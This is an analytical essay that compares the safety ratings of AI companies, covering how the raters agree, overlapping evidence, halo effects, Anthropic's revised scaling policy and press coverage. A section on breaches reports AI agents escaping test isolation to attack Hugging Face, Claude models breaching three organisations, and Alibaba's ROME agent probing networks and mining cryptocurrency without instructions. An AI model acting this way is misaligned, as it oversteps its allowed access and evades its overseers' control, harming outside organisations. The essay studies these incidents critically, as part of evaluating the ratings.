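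| Rating | Date | Anthropic's rank | Share of maximum | Gap to nearest rivals | Distance to an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | July 2026 | 1st of 9 | 62% | 9 ahead of OpenAI | 31 |
| SaferAI | March 2026 | 1st of 12 | 34% | 1 ahead of OpenAI | 56 |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 1st of 7 | 27% | 6 ahead of Google DeepMind | 63 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 4th of 13 | 46% | 5 ahead of Google, 20 behind AI21 Labs | 44 |
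| White House commitments | August 2025 | 2nd of 16 | 80% | 3 behind OpenAI | 10 |
| UK recommended practices | October 2023 | 1st of 6 | 82% | 7 ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft | 8 |

Anthropic's share of the maximum score ranges from 27% in Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch to 82% in the 2023 review, mostly because the raters asked for different things. The 2023 reviewers gave credit for a written answer, while Stein-Perlman wanted preparations for AI far more powerful than today's.

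In July 2026 Anthropic was 0.38 grade points ahead of OpenAI and 1.34 short of an A, a gap about three and a half times as large. The gaps were almost the same in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's scores put Anthropic 0.36 ahead and 1.33 short. In July Meta, in fourth place, was also 1.34 points behind Anthropic. To get an A, Anthropic would have had to improve by more than a full letter grade on average across the six domains.

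An A is a demanding standard. Someone who would accept a B could reasonably say that Anthropic had nearly earned one, since it was only 0.34 points short, slightly less than its lead over OpenAI. It had reached a B in governance and information sharing, but was at least 1.3 points below one on existential safety. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when they hardly differed on the largest risks.

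### How closely the raters agree

The AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch (2025) have five companies in common: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All three put Anthropic first among the five and xAI last. The correlation between scores is 0.94 for the index and AI Lab Watch, 0.87 for the index and SaferAI, and 0.72 for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Five companies are too few for these figures to be reliable, and much of the agreement comes from the easy distinction between Anthropic and xAI.

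The raters disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%, but SaferAI put Meta one point ahead. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that Meta's framework made clearer commitments to identify how harm could occur and to monitor models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. Other raters also count research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement one another because they measure different things. This explanation is convincing, but it also means that Anthropic's first places in three ratings only partly confirm one another.

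Investors have had a similar problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014. The correlation between pairs of ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Of the three components, the environment had the highest average correlation, at 0.53, and governance the lowest, at 0.30. The paper's figure for credit ratings was 0.99.

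Credit raters predict whether a borrower will default, and their predictions can later be checked. Berg (2025) argues in a later summary, *Aggregate Confusion*, that ESG raters will go on disagreeing because they have no single measurable outcome of this kind. Raters of AI companies don't have one either, yet their scores for these five companies are closer together than ESG raters' scores are. This may be because the companies differ more from one another than large listed companies usually do. The raters may also have more in common than ESG raters do.

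Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators used by ESG raters into 64 categories and traced the raters' disagreement to three causes. Differences in scope, where one rater covers a subject that another leaves out, explained 38% of it. Differences in how much weight raters give each subject explained only 6%. The remaining 56% came from measurement, where raters cover the same subject but judge it differently. For example, one might assess a company's treatment of workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue.

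All three causes also affect ratings of AI companies. Anthropic ranks fourth in the transparency index mostly because of scope, as that index includes many questions about training data and computing power that the safety ratings leave out. Weights matter more than usual in SaferAI's ratings because the top two companies are so close. If governance counted for half as much as each of the other dimensions, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 32%. In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment dominated the weighting.

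### The same evidence in several ratings

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index takes its four indicators on safety frameworks from SaferAI. The institute also received the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings, so two sets of graders assessed the same companies on the same subjects with much of the same material. This overlap provides an unusual chance to examine how safety is measured.

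The ratings mostly agreed about the order of the companies. In July 2026 the institute's panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. SaferAI's order was the same, except that it put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind. The ratings disagreed much more about how good the frameworks were. A B- is at least 63% of the maximum, but SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%. Some of the difference may be due to the scales. The panel also had a newer version of Anthropic's framework, but that version had a weaker pause commitment, which is unlikely to explain a higher mark.

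The panel evidently didn't copy SaferAI's scores. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ on these indicators, although SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind 15 points below Anthropic that July. The panel's agreement with SaferAI in 2026 is therefore somewhat more informative, but both groups still used SaferAI's idea of what a framework should contain.

The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for one of its four indicators on existential safety. Its staff added papers published since the list was last updated and research by companies that Stein-Perlman didn't cover. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the material from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch would account for about 21% of the overall score.

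This borrowing doesn't explain why Anthropic came first. If each letter grade counts at its minimum value, Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.45 points across all six domains. Its lead would grow to nearly 0.6 without safety frameworks and existential safety, the two domains with borrowed material.

Raters also overlap in smaller ways. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for their evidence that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the danger thresholds in the company's draft framework. Some people have also worked on more than one project. Stein-Perlman's part in the 2023 review is one example, and another is Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote both the White House study and the transparency index. None of this is improper, and it would be wasteful for each group to collect the same information again, but a mistake by one group can spread to others.

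The companies' own documents are a much larger source of overlap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example. SaferAI scored it, the Future of Life Institute's panel and Stein-Perlman considered it, and it earned Anthropic points in the White House study and the 2023 review.

If the policy makes Anthropic look more careful than it is, several raters will probably overrate the company, and comparing their results won't reveal the mistake. Under a standard statistical formula, three raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.5 independent opinions, and at 0.8 they count as less than 1.2. Nobody knows the correlation for AI ratings, because calculating it would require knowing how safely the companies actually behave.

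Evidence from outsiders is therefore especially valuable. Much of the current harms domain in the AI Safety Index consists of benchmarks run by outside groups, including Stanford researchers and the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic received a B- in that domain and OpenAI a C, which supports Anthropic's lead with evidence the company did not produce. But the benchmarks are not very demanding. One reviewer said passing them showed only "basic functionality", and the Future of Life Institute itself describes benchmark performance as a floor. The grades also reflect other evidence, such as lawsuits over deaths linked to OpenAI's products.

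### Credit for openness

A company that publishes its research, policies and test results gains a reputation for caring about safety and gives graders something to reward. Its reputation and its grades could therefore rise together even if it became no more careful.

The AI Safety Index is vulnerable to this problem. Judging by the letter grades, about three-fifths of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in July 2026 came from governance and information sharing. Without those two domains, the lead would fall from 0.45 points to less than 0.3. The governance domain also partly measures disclosure. One of its four indicators is how much a company publishes about its whistleblowing system, and the Future of Life Institute describes the whole domain in terms of how openly companies share information. The other indicators cover more than disclosure. For example, reviewers marked some companies down for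 treating whistleblowers in ways that did not match their policies.

Companies that answer the institute's survey also tend to rank higher. The five that answered it for the July 2026 edition took the top five places, and the four that did not came last. This doesn't prove that not answering lowered their grades, since a company that neglects safety may also neglect surveys. Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, which did not. But Berg and colleagues learned from the rating agency S&P Global that some ESG raters make it impossible for a company to score well on a question it leaves unanswered, however well it performs.

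Transparency ratings explicitly reward disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the record behind Anthropic's score in the transparency index, includes a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Stanford CRFM also found that developers who let anyone download their models scored higher as a group than those who did not. That difference has more to do with how companies release their products than with how carefully they manage severe risks.

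Anthropic is more open about safety than about how it builds its models, so raters who ask mainly about safety give it credit for the same publications that built its reputation. They have good reason to ask about safety, but their grades would be a stronger check on that reputation if the raters could observe what the company does in private.

Disclosure also exposes a company to criticism, so raters can reasonably give credit for it, as long as they don't present the grade as a measure of the company's private conduct.

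Ratings can also change what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues hope that public assessment will push companies to improve, but acknowledge that it may encourage them to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. Berg and colleagues warn that executives whose pay depends on ESG scores might "hit the target" but "miss the point". Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue against standardising ESG ratings, partly because companies could manipulate a single agreed measure. They also think that the existing ratings contain useful information despite their disagreement, especially about the link between ESG scores and stock returns. The risk of manipulation is also a reason to keep several kinds of AI rating, because a company would find it harder to write its documents to suit all of them.

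### The halo effect among graders

Berg and colleagues found evidence of a halo effect among ESG raters, meaning that a rater who scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. In the categories that raters had in common, the company being rated explained 22% of the variation in scores. Taking into account which rater had assessed that company raised this to 38%. When they first allowed for each company's strengths and weaknesses in particular categories, the same step raised the figure from 47% to 62%. Raters' overall views of companies therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories was enough to explain three-quarters of the overall rating.

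The researchers could not determine the cause. One possibility is that rating agencies assign each analyst to particular companies, so an analyst's general opinion of a company affects all its scores. Another is that agencies mark companies down for unanswered questions, which would lower a company's scores in many categories even if the analyst were unbiased.

The Future of Life Institute's process should reduce the first problem, because its reviewers grade the domains they know about and see all the companies side by side. SaferAI offers less protection, because a single researcher made most of the initial scores. Stelling and colleagues say the team kept reviewing those scores until few disagreements were left, which makes them more consistent but doesn't correct for a good impression that all the researchers share. AI Lab Watch had the least protection, because Stein-Perlman scored everything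 himself.

A small halo effect could change the order at the top. If every reviewer had raised Anthropic's grade by one step, about a third of a grade point, in every domain in July 2026, this would account for most of its lead over OpenAI, but only about half of its lead over Google DeepMind and a quarter of its lead over Meta. An even smaller bias could explain Anthropic's one-point lead in SaferAI's ratings.

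Raters could prevent a halo effect by hiding the companies' names from graders, but none of the raters in the first table reports doing so. The Future of Life Institute and Stelling and colleagues both review earlier ratings of AI companies, and neither mentions a blind one. Complete blinding would be hard, because an expert would recognise Anthropic from a phrase such as "AI Safety Levels" and OpenAI from a well-known lawsuit. But graders could score individual passages, such as a promise to protect whistleblowers, without knowing which company wrote them. A rater could also give two groups of graders the same passage under different company names. If it scored higher as Anthropic's than as Meta's, the difference would directly measure the halo effect.

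SaferAI's published quotations are a good answer to the suspicion of bias because they would expose gross favouritism. They help less in borderline cases, where a framework might deserve either 25% or 50% and a rater's good impression of the company could decide the score without anyone noticing.

Anthropic also loses some categories. OpenAI leads in two of SaferAI's four dimensions and in risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, and Google DeepMind leads in three of AI Lab Watch's seven categories. Stein-Perlman also scored Anthropic far higher for supporting safety research than for preventing scheming. Graders who simply admired the company would not have produced such uneven scores. A smaller bias is still possible, since an effect like the one in ESG ratings would explain less than half of the variation. Averaging the ratings would not remove this bias because the errors are not random,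 as Berg and colleagues point out for ESG.

### What a low grade means

Anthropic falls well short of full marks in all three broad safety ratings. Whether this is damning depends partly on whether any company does better. SaferAI's peer ceiling helps to answer that, and we can calculate a rough version for the other ratings. The last column of this table shows the score of an imaginary company that matched the best-rated company in every category.

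| Rating | Anthropic | Best in every category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 62% | 62–63% |
| SaferAI, March 2026 | 34% | 38% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 29% |
| White House commitments, August 2025 | 80% | at least 93% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 46% | at least 95% |

The first three figures in the last column are conservative because they treat each domain, dimension or category as a whole, and a company that leads in one may still do badly on some of the practices within it. SaferAI calculates its own ceiling criterion by criterion and gets 51% instead of 38%. The Future of Life Institute doesn't publish grades for individual indicators, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for its index.

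In the last two ratings, Anthropic lost points mostly for not doing things that other companies have already done. It could reach 93% on the White House commitments by matching OpenAI on the four indicators where only OpenAI earned the point. Its 80% is also less impressive than it looks, because the first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, according to Longterm Wiki. In the transparency index, IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. IBM may have less to lose by disclosing, since it doesn't compete to build the most powerful models, but Anthropic's 46% still results largely from its own decisions.

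On AI Lab Watch, by contrast, even the imaginary company scores only 29%, because no developer scored more than 12% for preventing misuse, 8% for preventing scheming or 5% for extreme security. Anthropic's 27% therefore reflects the whole industry more than it reflects Anthropic. The scores may be low because Stein-Perlman asked for things nobody yet knows how to do, or because every company was neglecting things it could have done. A reader can't tell which from the percentage and has to look at the individual actions.

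Comparing companies with their peers helps someone who is choosing among them, such as an engineer with several job offers. It is a poor guide for a government deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, because the best company in a careless industry may still be careless. An ideal standard is more useful for that decision, if it reflects what reduces danger. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI suggest that matching the best peers could make companies substantially safer, but they say this assumes that better frameworks lead to lower risk.

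An ideal standard can also reveal omissions that every company shares. One indicator in the AI Safety Index is whether a company runs human uplift trials, controlled experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people do something harmful. The Future of Life Institute reports that none of the nine companies had run them for the flagship models it assessed in July 2026, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Comparing Anthropic only with its peers would not reveal this omission. Such trials are expensive and need careful safeguards, but they don't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

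## Whether grades and conduct moved together

If a rating measures conduct, it should change when a company's conduct does. The third and fourth editions of the AI Safety Index can be used to check this for Anthropic, because the company did several notable things between their evidence cut-offs, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. In one week of February, it dropped its pause commitment and refused a demand from the Pentagon, which hurt the company considerably. Its overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66 between the two editions.

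### Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the changes when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The first was that tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing them did not prove that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second was that governments had acted slowly and cared more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which called security against the most capable hacking organisations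 "currently not possible".

These reasons explain why Anthropic might fail to meet its own requirements, but a pause commitment is meant for that situation, and a company can pause without anyone's help. The argument for dropping the commitment is about competition. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that Anthropic expected to lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind less careful developers. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

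It is less clear how much Anthropic's conduct changed. Williams and Freund point out that the company kept all its existing safeguards. The clause about competitors had also made its promise to pause conditional for some time, though many people believed the promise was binding and Anthropic did not correct them. The bigger losses are commitments about the future. Anthropic no longer commits on its own to protecting model weights against state hackers, or to making an affirmative case for safety once its models can automate much of its research. It now recommends similar measures to the whole industry. In exchange, it promised a public list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally.

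Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

### A weaker promise and a higher grade

The Future of Life Institute raised Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to B- in its first edition after the revision. The table compares the December 2025 and July 2026 grades of Anthropic and the three companies that the panel accused of similar retreats.

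| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B → C+ | B → C+ | C+ → C+ | D → D+ |
| Current harms | C+ → B- | C- → C | C → C | D+ → D- |
| Safety frameworks | C+ → B- | C+ → C+ | C+ → C | D+ → C- |
| Existential safety | D → D+ | D → D+ | D → D | F → F |
| Governance and accountability | B- → B | C+ → C | C- → C- | D → D+ |
| Information sharing | A- → B+ | B → B- | C → B- | D- → D+ |
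| Overall score | 2.67 → 2.66 | 2.31 → 2.28 | 2.08 → 2.01 | 1.10 → 1.32 |

Anthropic's grades rose by one step in four domains, but fell by one step in information sharing and by two in risk assessment. These falls explain why its total hardly moved, but not why its framework received a better grade.

Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, but the underlying score may have barely changed. If the institute rounds domain grades down, as it appears to, a C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and a B- covers scores from 2.7 to just under 3.0. The score could therefore have risen by anything from almost nothing to nearly 0.7. New indicators don't explain the rise, because both editions used the same four in this domain.

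The reviewers' comments best support the explanation that Anthropic added detail. They judged its framework the most detailed, and praised its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers, the executive responsible for the policy, and its provisions for outside review. They could also read the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to meet new legal requirements. Williams and Freund still called it recent in March 2026, so the panel had probably not seen it in December. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are close to areas that SaferAI had criticised the older policy for leaving out. Its figures for large-scale harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, match the definition in California's SB 53. Part of the higher grade may therefore be due to legislation.

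Some of this detail deserved less credit than it may have received. The institute's grading sheet calls Anthropic's annual outside review "a positive change from previous commitments". But Williams and Freund list it among the commitments that Anthropic kept, and SaferAI had already given credit for it under the older policy. The panel also praised the external reviews of risk reports, although Anthropic said in February that none of its current models required one yet. (It was already running pilots.)

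The panel had also changed. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left after December, and Robert Trager joined. Newman and Trager both specialise in governance, so they may well have graded this domain. If four people graded it, replacing a C+ with a B+ would have raised the average by 0.25, which could be enough for a higher letter. There is some evidence that the new panel was not more lenient, since OpenAI and xAI did not revise their frameworks between the two editions, and OpenAI's grade stayed the same while xAI's fell. Still, a new reviewer might have liked Anthropic's document in particular. The institute could settle this by recalculating both grades using only the six reviewers who served on both panels.

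The reviewers noticed that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund's change of mind shows how an informed reader could regret that loss and still think the new document better overall. However, Trager also works with GovAI, so their view is not entirely independent of the panel's. The B- is therefore defensible as a judgment of the whole framework, but someone who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's safety policy had improved and would not learn that the company had withdrawn its best-known promise.

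The other three companies' grades do not follow their retreats either. Google DeepMind's framework grade fell by a step, Meta's rose by one and OpenAI's stayed the same. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, so the panel could already have marked it down in December. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions in 2026, so publishing a new version was not enough to raise a company's grade.

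Anthropic's overall score would have changed little even if the panel had judged the retreat harshly. A framework grade one full letter lower would have lowered its July score by about 0.17 points, to 2.49, still ahead of OpenAI's.

### Military work under a new indicator

Anthropic's grade for current harms also rose from C+ to B-, in the first edition with questions about military work and major safety incidents. The rise seems surprising, because the reviewers criticised the company's military engagements.

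Much of the conduct took place before the institute had an indicator for it. Anthropic announced a partnership with the software company Palantir in November 2024 to supply its models to US intelligence and defence agencies, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The December 2025 panel had no indicator that covered either deal. Criticism of such work appeared in July 2026 partly because the institute had begun to ask about it.

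But some of the conduct was new, and some of that reflected well on Anthropic. On 26 February 2026, two days after the company announced its revised policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, insisting on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American company, and told commanders to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic sued. Keeping a limit despite such penalties is much better evidence of commitment than publishing one. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on 28 February, and added explicit wording against domestic surveillance after a public backlash.

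On the same day, a strike hit the school in Minab, Iran, and killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The institute's grading sheet cites Washington Post reports suggesting that Claude may have been involved as part of a Palantir targeting system. The US military had not finished its investigation by the cut-off, and Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied a role. A week after the reviewers received their evidence, Bloomberg reported an interview in which Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. If he is right, the company could keep both its limits and still contribute to a strike like this one.

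The reviewers praised Anthropic's "good hard red lines" and its performance on safety benchmarks. Anthropic therefore received both credit and criticism on the new indicator, and the benchmarks may have affected its grade more than either. The panel was also judging newer models than in December. The comments don't show how individual reviewers weighed these factors, so the B- is weak evidence of what they thought of Anthropic's military work alone.

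OpenAI's grade for current harms also rose, from C- to C, although the new indicator on incidents listed five cases in which families, prosecutors or others had connected ChatGPT with deaths. Researchers found that xAI's Grok chatbot had created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks in early 2026, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI's grade for current harms was an F in both December and July, and it could not have fallen because F is the lowest grade.

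### Breaches disclosed after the cut-off

Two serious incidents came to light soon after the July grades. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. An independent investigation by METR, reported in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Those tests dated back to April, so some of the conduct may have come before the cut-off, but the reviewers could not have known about it.

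None of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators directly measures whether a company keeps a model securely isolated while testing it. The closest indicator, in the existential safety domain, covers how a company monitors and restrains models in internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+ in that domain, so the panel had not given them high marks for being prepared. The institute had also reasonably warned that companies were not examining the risks of internal use closely enough, but it did not mention escapes from tests.

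The risk assessment indicators reward companies for testing dangerous capabilities and for trying hard to bring them out. OpenAI ranked first in this category. A company that runs many realistic hacking tests learns more about its models, but each test also creates a risk that a model will attack a real target, which a company that runs no such tests avoids. High marks for testing therefore don't show that a company contains its models well, and the index could usefully grade testing and containment separately.

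An earlier case suggests how the panel might treat such breaches in the next edition. During a training run at Alibaba, an agent called ROME probed internal networks without instructions, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall, not the research team, detected the activity. The company described the episode in a research paper, and the panel said it had "properly addressed" the problem. Alibaba Cloud's grade for current harms rose from D+ to C-. The incident indicator covers both the harm and the company's response, so a failure may do little damage to a company's grade if the company discloses and fixes it. This encourages disclosure, which outsiders need, but it also weakens any connection between the grade and how often failures occur.

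These breaches are not enough evidence to conclude that the index failed to predict trouble, or that the two leading companies are the most dangerous. A test of prediction would need many more companies and a definition of an incident set in advance. It would also have to account for how many tests each company runs and how likely the company is to notice and report a breach. A developer with no disclosed incidents may have secure tests, few tests or poor monitoring.

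### What companies changed after being graded

The clearest improvement on a graded practice is Anthropic's whistleblowing policy. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that the company had shared more details of the policy and promised to release a public version soon. By June 2026 Anthropic had published the policy, and its governance grade had risen from B- to B. The December grades cannot have caused the promise, because Anthropic made it before they came out. The earlier editions or the institute's survey might have helped. California's SB 53 also added pressure, because it protects employees who report serious dangers and requires an anonymous internal channel.

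On other subjects, Anthropic did not do what the panel asked. In December the institute advised the company to replace qualitative danger thresholds with quantitative ones, and in July the institute gave nearly the same advice. It had also urged Anthropic to use credibly independent evaluators, but a reviewer in July still found no independent audit.

Meta followed more of the advice it received than the other low-scoring companies did. The December report recommended that Meta answer the survey, assess risks more thoroughly and share more information. By the next cut-off, Meta had answered the survey, evaluated its models more extensively, internally and with outsiders, and published a new framework that covered loss of control. Meta was the only one of the eight companies in both editions whose overall score rose. The timing is consistent with the rating having influenced Meta, but the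 reviewers associated its new attitude to risk with a change of leadership. They also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts what someone may say about the company, despite the panel's earlier call for better protection of whistleblowers.

In December the institute told the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. These were its most basic recommendations, and by June none of the companies had followed either. Z.ai had indicated in 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it received a failing grade in that domain in July. One reviewer described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity". These companies may care more about Chinese regulators than about an American nonprofit.

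Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December edition and five of nine for July, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Axios reported a claim by Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He pointed out that more than half had taken part, compared with little or no interest at first. He may know of such discussions, but he has a stake in the survey's success, and answering a questionnaire does not show that a company has changed how it builds its models.

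xAI's withdrawal also makes its own grades harder to interpret. Its governance grade fell from D to F and its information-sharing grade from C to D, perhaps partly because the reviewers had no survey answers to go on. Other criticisms are harder to explain that way, such as the one that its tests included no data on automated AI research. Nobody outside the company knows why it stopped answering. A poor grade might encourage one company to cooperate and convince another that cooperation isn't worth the trouble.

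### How to detect an effect of ratings

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examined several hundred companies around the time an environmental rating agency expanded its coverage. Many received their first rating because of the expansion, not because of anything they had just done. Companies with poor first ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none.

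The comparison with the other companies is essential because poorly rated companies might have improved anyway, whether from a new law that applied to everyone or from a return to normal after an unusually bad year had lowered their first rating. The study also measured improvement using the emissions that companies report to the US government. If the researchers had used the agency's own next ratings instead, they could have mistaken better paperwork for cleaner factories.

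The AI Safety Index offers neither advantage so far. The Future of Life Institute grades almost all of the most prominent developers, so few similar ungraded companies remain for comparison. Most of the changes described above appear only in the index's own evidence. New laws in California, New York and the European Union have also pushed companies towards several of the practices it grades. The results don't show the pattern that Chatterji and Toffel found either. Of the five companies with an overall grade of D or D- in December, only Meta improved, and the other four fell by 0.11 to 0.55 points.

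Mistral's addition to the index in July 2026 resembles the expansion in the environmental study, since the institute graded it for the first time and ranked it last. Researchers could compare its later conduct with that of similar developers outside the index, but a single company would not prove much. Comparing practices within companies may be a better test. If ratings influence companies, the practices that the institute grades should improve faster than comparable practices it leaves out, such as isolating models during tests. Even then, researchers would need evidence from outside the companies to tell whether the improvements had made anyone safer.

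## How the press used the grades

The Future of Life Institute wants the AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Few people will read its grading sheets, so most of that pressure has to come through journalists. How well the grades can correct a company's reputation therefore depends on which results reporters choose, how accurately they report them, and whether they still cite them after the first week.

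### What the headlines led with

Every edition of the index has ranked Anthropic first and given the whole field low grades. Most headlines have emphasized the low grades. Tom's Guide covered the first edition in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. A year later, The Inquirer ran the Reuters story *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), and The Hans India ran *Global AI Leaders Fail to Meet Key Safety Standards, New Report Warns*. Kulp (2025) led with the failing marks on existential safety in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, a Tech Brew article that Fortune republished.

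In July 2026, NDTV carried a report by the news agency AFP about the AI industry lagging on safety. Digital Journal ran the same report as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). In Paraguay, La Nación published *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026) ("AI companies do not meet safety standards, report warns"). A month later, eWEEK led with the fact that no major developer had scored above a C+.

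Other outlets led with the retreat from earlier safety commitments. Axios did so on the day of release, as did WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the public radio programme Here & Now. Two days later, the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun published 민's (2026) *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* ("AI companies absorbed in development as safety retreats").

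Only three headlines were about rank. Voronoi, a data-visualisation site, ran a chart titled *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report*, which is straightforward praise. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* focuses on the bottom of the ranking. Krishan's headline puts "safest" in quotation marks and then mentions a deadly missile strike.

The table classifies all fifteen items. An item counts as mentioning limits of method if it gives any reason to doubt the grades or the comparisons between companies, even if that reason came from a company that did badly. A dash marks an item classified by its headline alone.

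| Outlet | Date | Headline leads with | Sets grade against safety reputation | Mentions limits of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide | December 2024 | Low grades | No | No |
| Semafor | 18 July 2025 | Low grades | Yes | Yes |
| The Inquirer (Reuters) | 4 December 2025 | Low grades | – | – |
| Kulp (Fortune) | 5 December 2025 | Low grades | No | No |
| The Independent | December 2025 | Rank | No | No |
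| The Hans India | Undated, on the December 2025 edition | Low grades | – | – |
| Voronoi | January 2026 | Rank | No | Yes |
| Axios | 7 July 2026 | Weaker commitments | No | Yes |
| WKNO | 7 July 2026 | Weaker commitments | – | – |
| NDTV (AFP) | July 2026 | Low grades | No | Yes |
| Digital Journal (AFP) | 8 July 2026 | Low grades | – | – |
| La Nación | 8 July 2026 | Low grades | – | – |
| 민 (Seoul Shinmun) | 9 July 2026 | Weaker commitments | No | No |
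| Krishan (newsletter) | 9 July 2026 | Rank | No | No |
| eWEEK | 9 August 2026 | Low grades | No | Yes |

Nine headlines lead with low grades, three with rank, and three with weaker commitments. Ten items were also classified by their text. One of these compares a grade with a company's reputation for safety, and five mention limits of the grading method.

The articles are more balanced than their headlines. Eight of the ten report both that Anthropic was at or near the top and that its grade was in the C range. People who see only the headlines mostly learn that the industry did badly. That warning is useful, but it does not help them compare Anthropic with OpenAI, so it does not change Anthropic's reputation relative to other companies.

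These counts come from a convenience sample of items found in searches, so they can't show how the press as a whole behaved. Eight of the fifteen items concern the July 2026 edition. Only Semafor's is mainly about SaferAI, and none is about AI Lab Watch. The items are also not independent, since two carry the same AFP story and 민 draws on Axios. The table covers only five of the 28 entries in the Future of Life Institute's list of outlets that covered its first three editions. The missing outlets include the New York Times, the Financial Times, the Economist and the New Yorker, which may have treated the grades quite differently.

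The Future of Life Institute probably influenced reporters' headlines. Its press release for the second edition (Hardin, 2025) was titled *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, followed by a statement that all the companies were still falling short. The title of Cumming's release that December was entirely about companies falling short. In its July 2026 newsletter, the institute called the results "largely disappointing", although the first finding it listed was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had stayed on top. A headline about low grades is therefore weak evidence that the reporter had questioned any company's reputation.

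### Four accounts of Anthropic's result

Semafor used a rating most directly as a check on reputation. Reporting on SaferAI's second round of ratings in July 2025, it wrote that AI companies were nowhere near strong risk management, "even the ones touting AI safety like Anthropic". But SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, told Semafor that companies had not even written down their plans at first, and that doing so had been a big step for many of them.

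Semafor's readers learned that a reputation for safety did not guarantee good risk management. But Semafor did not mention that Anthropic had the highest score, so readers could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had done no better than its competitors.

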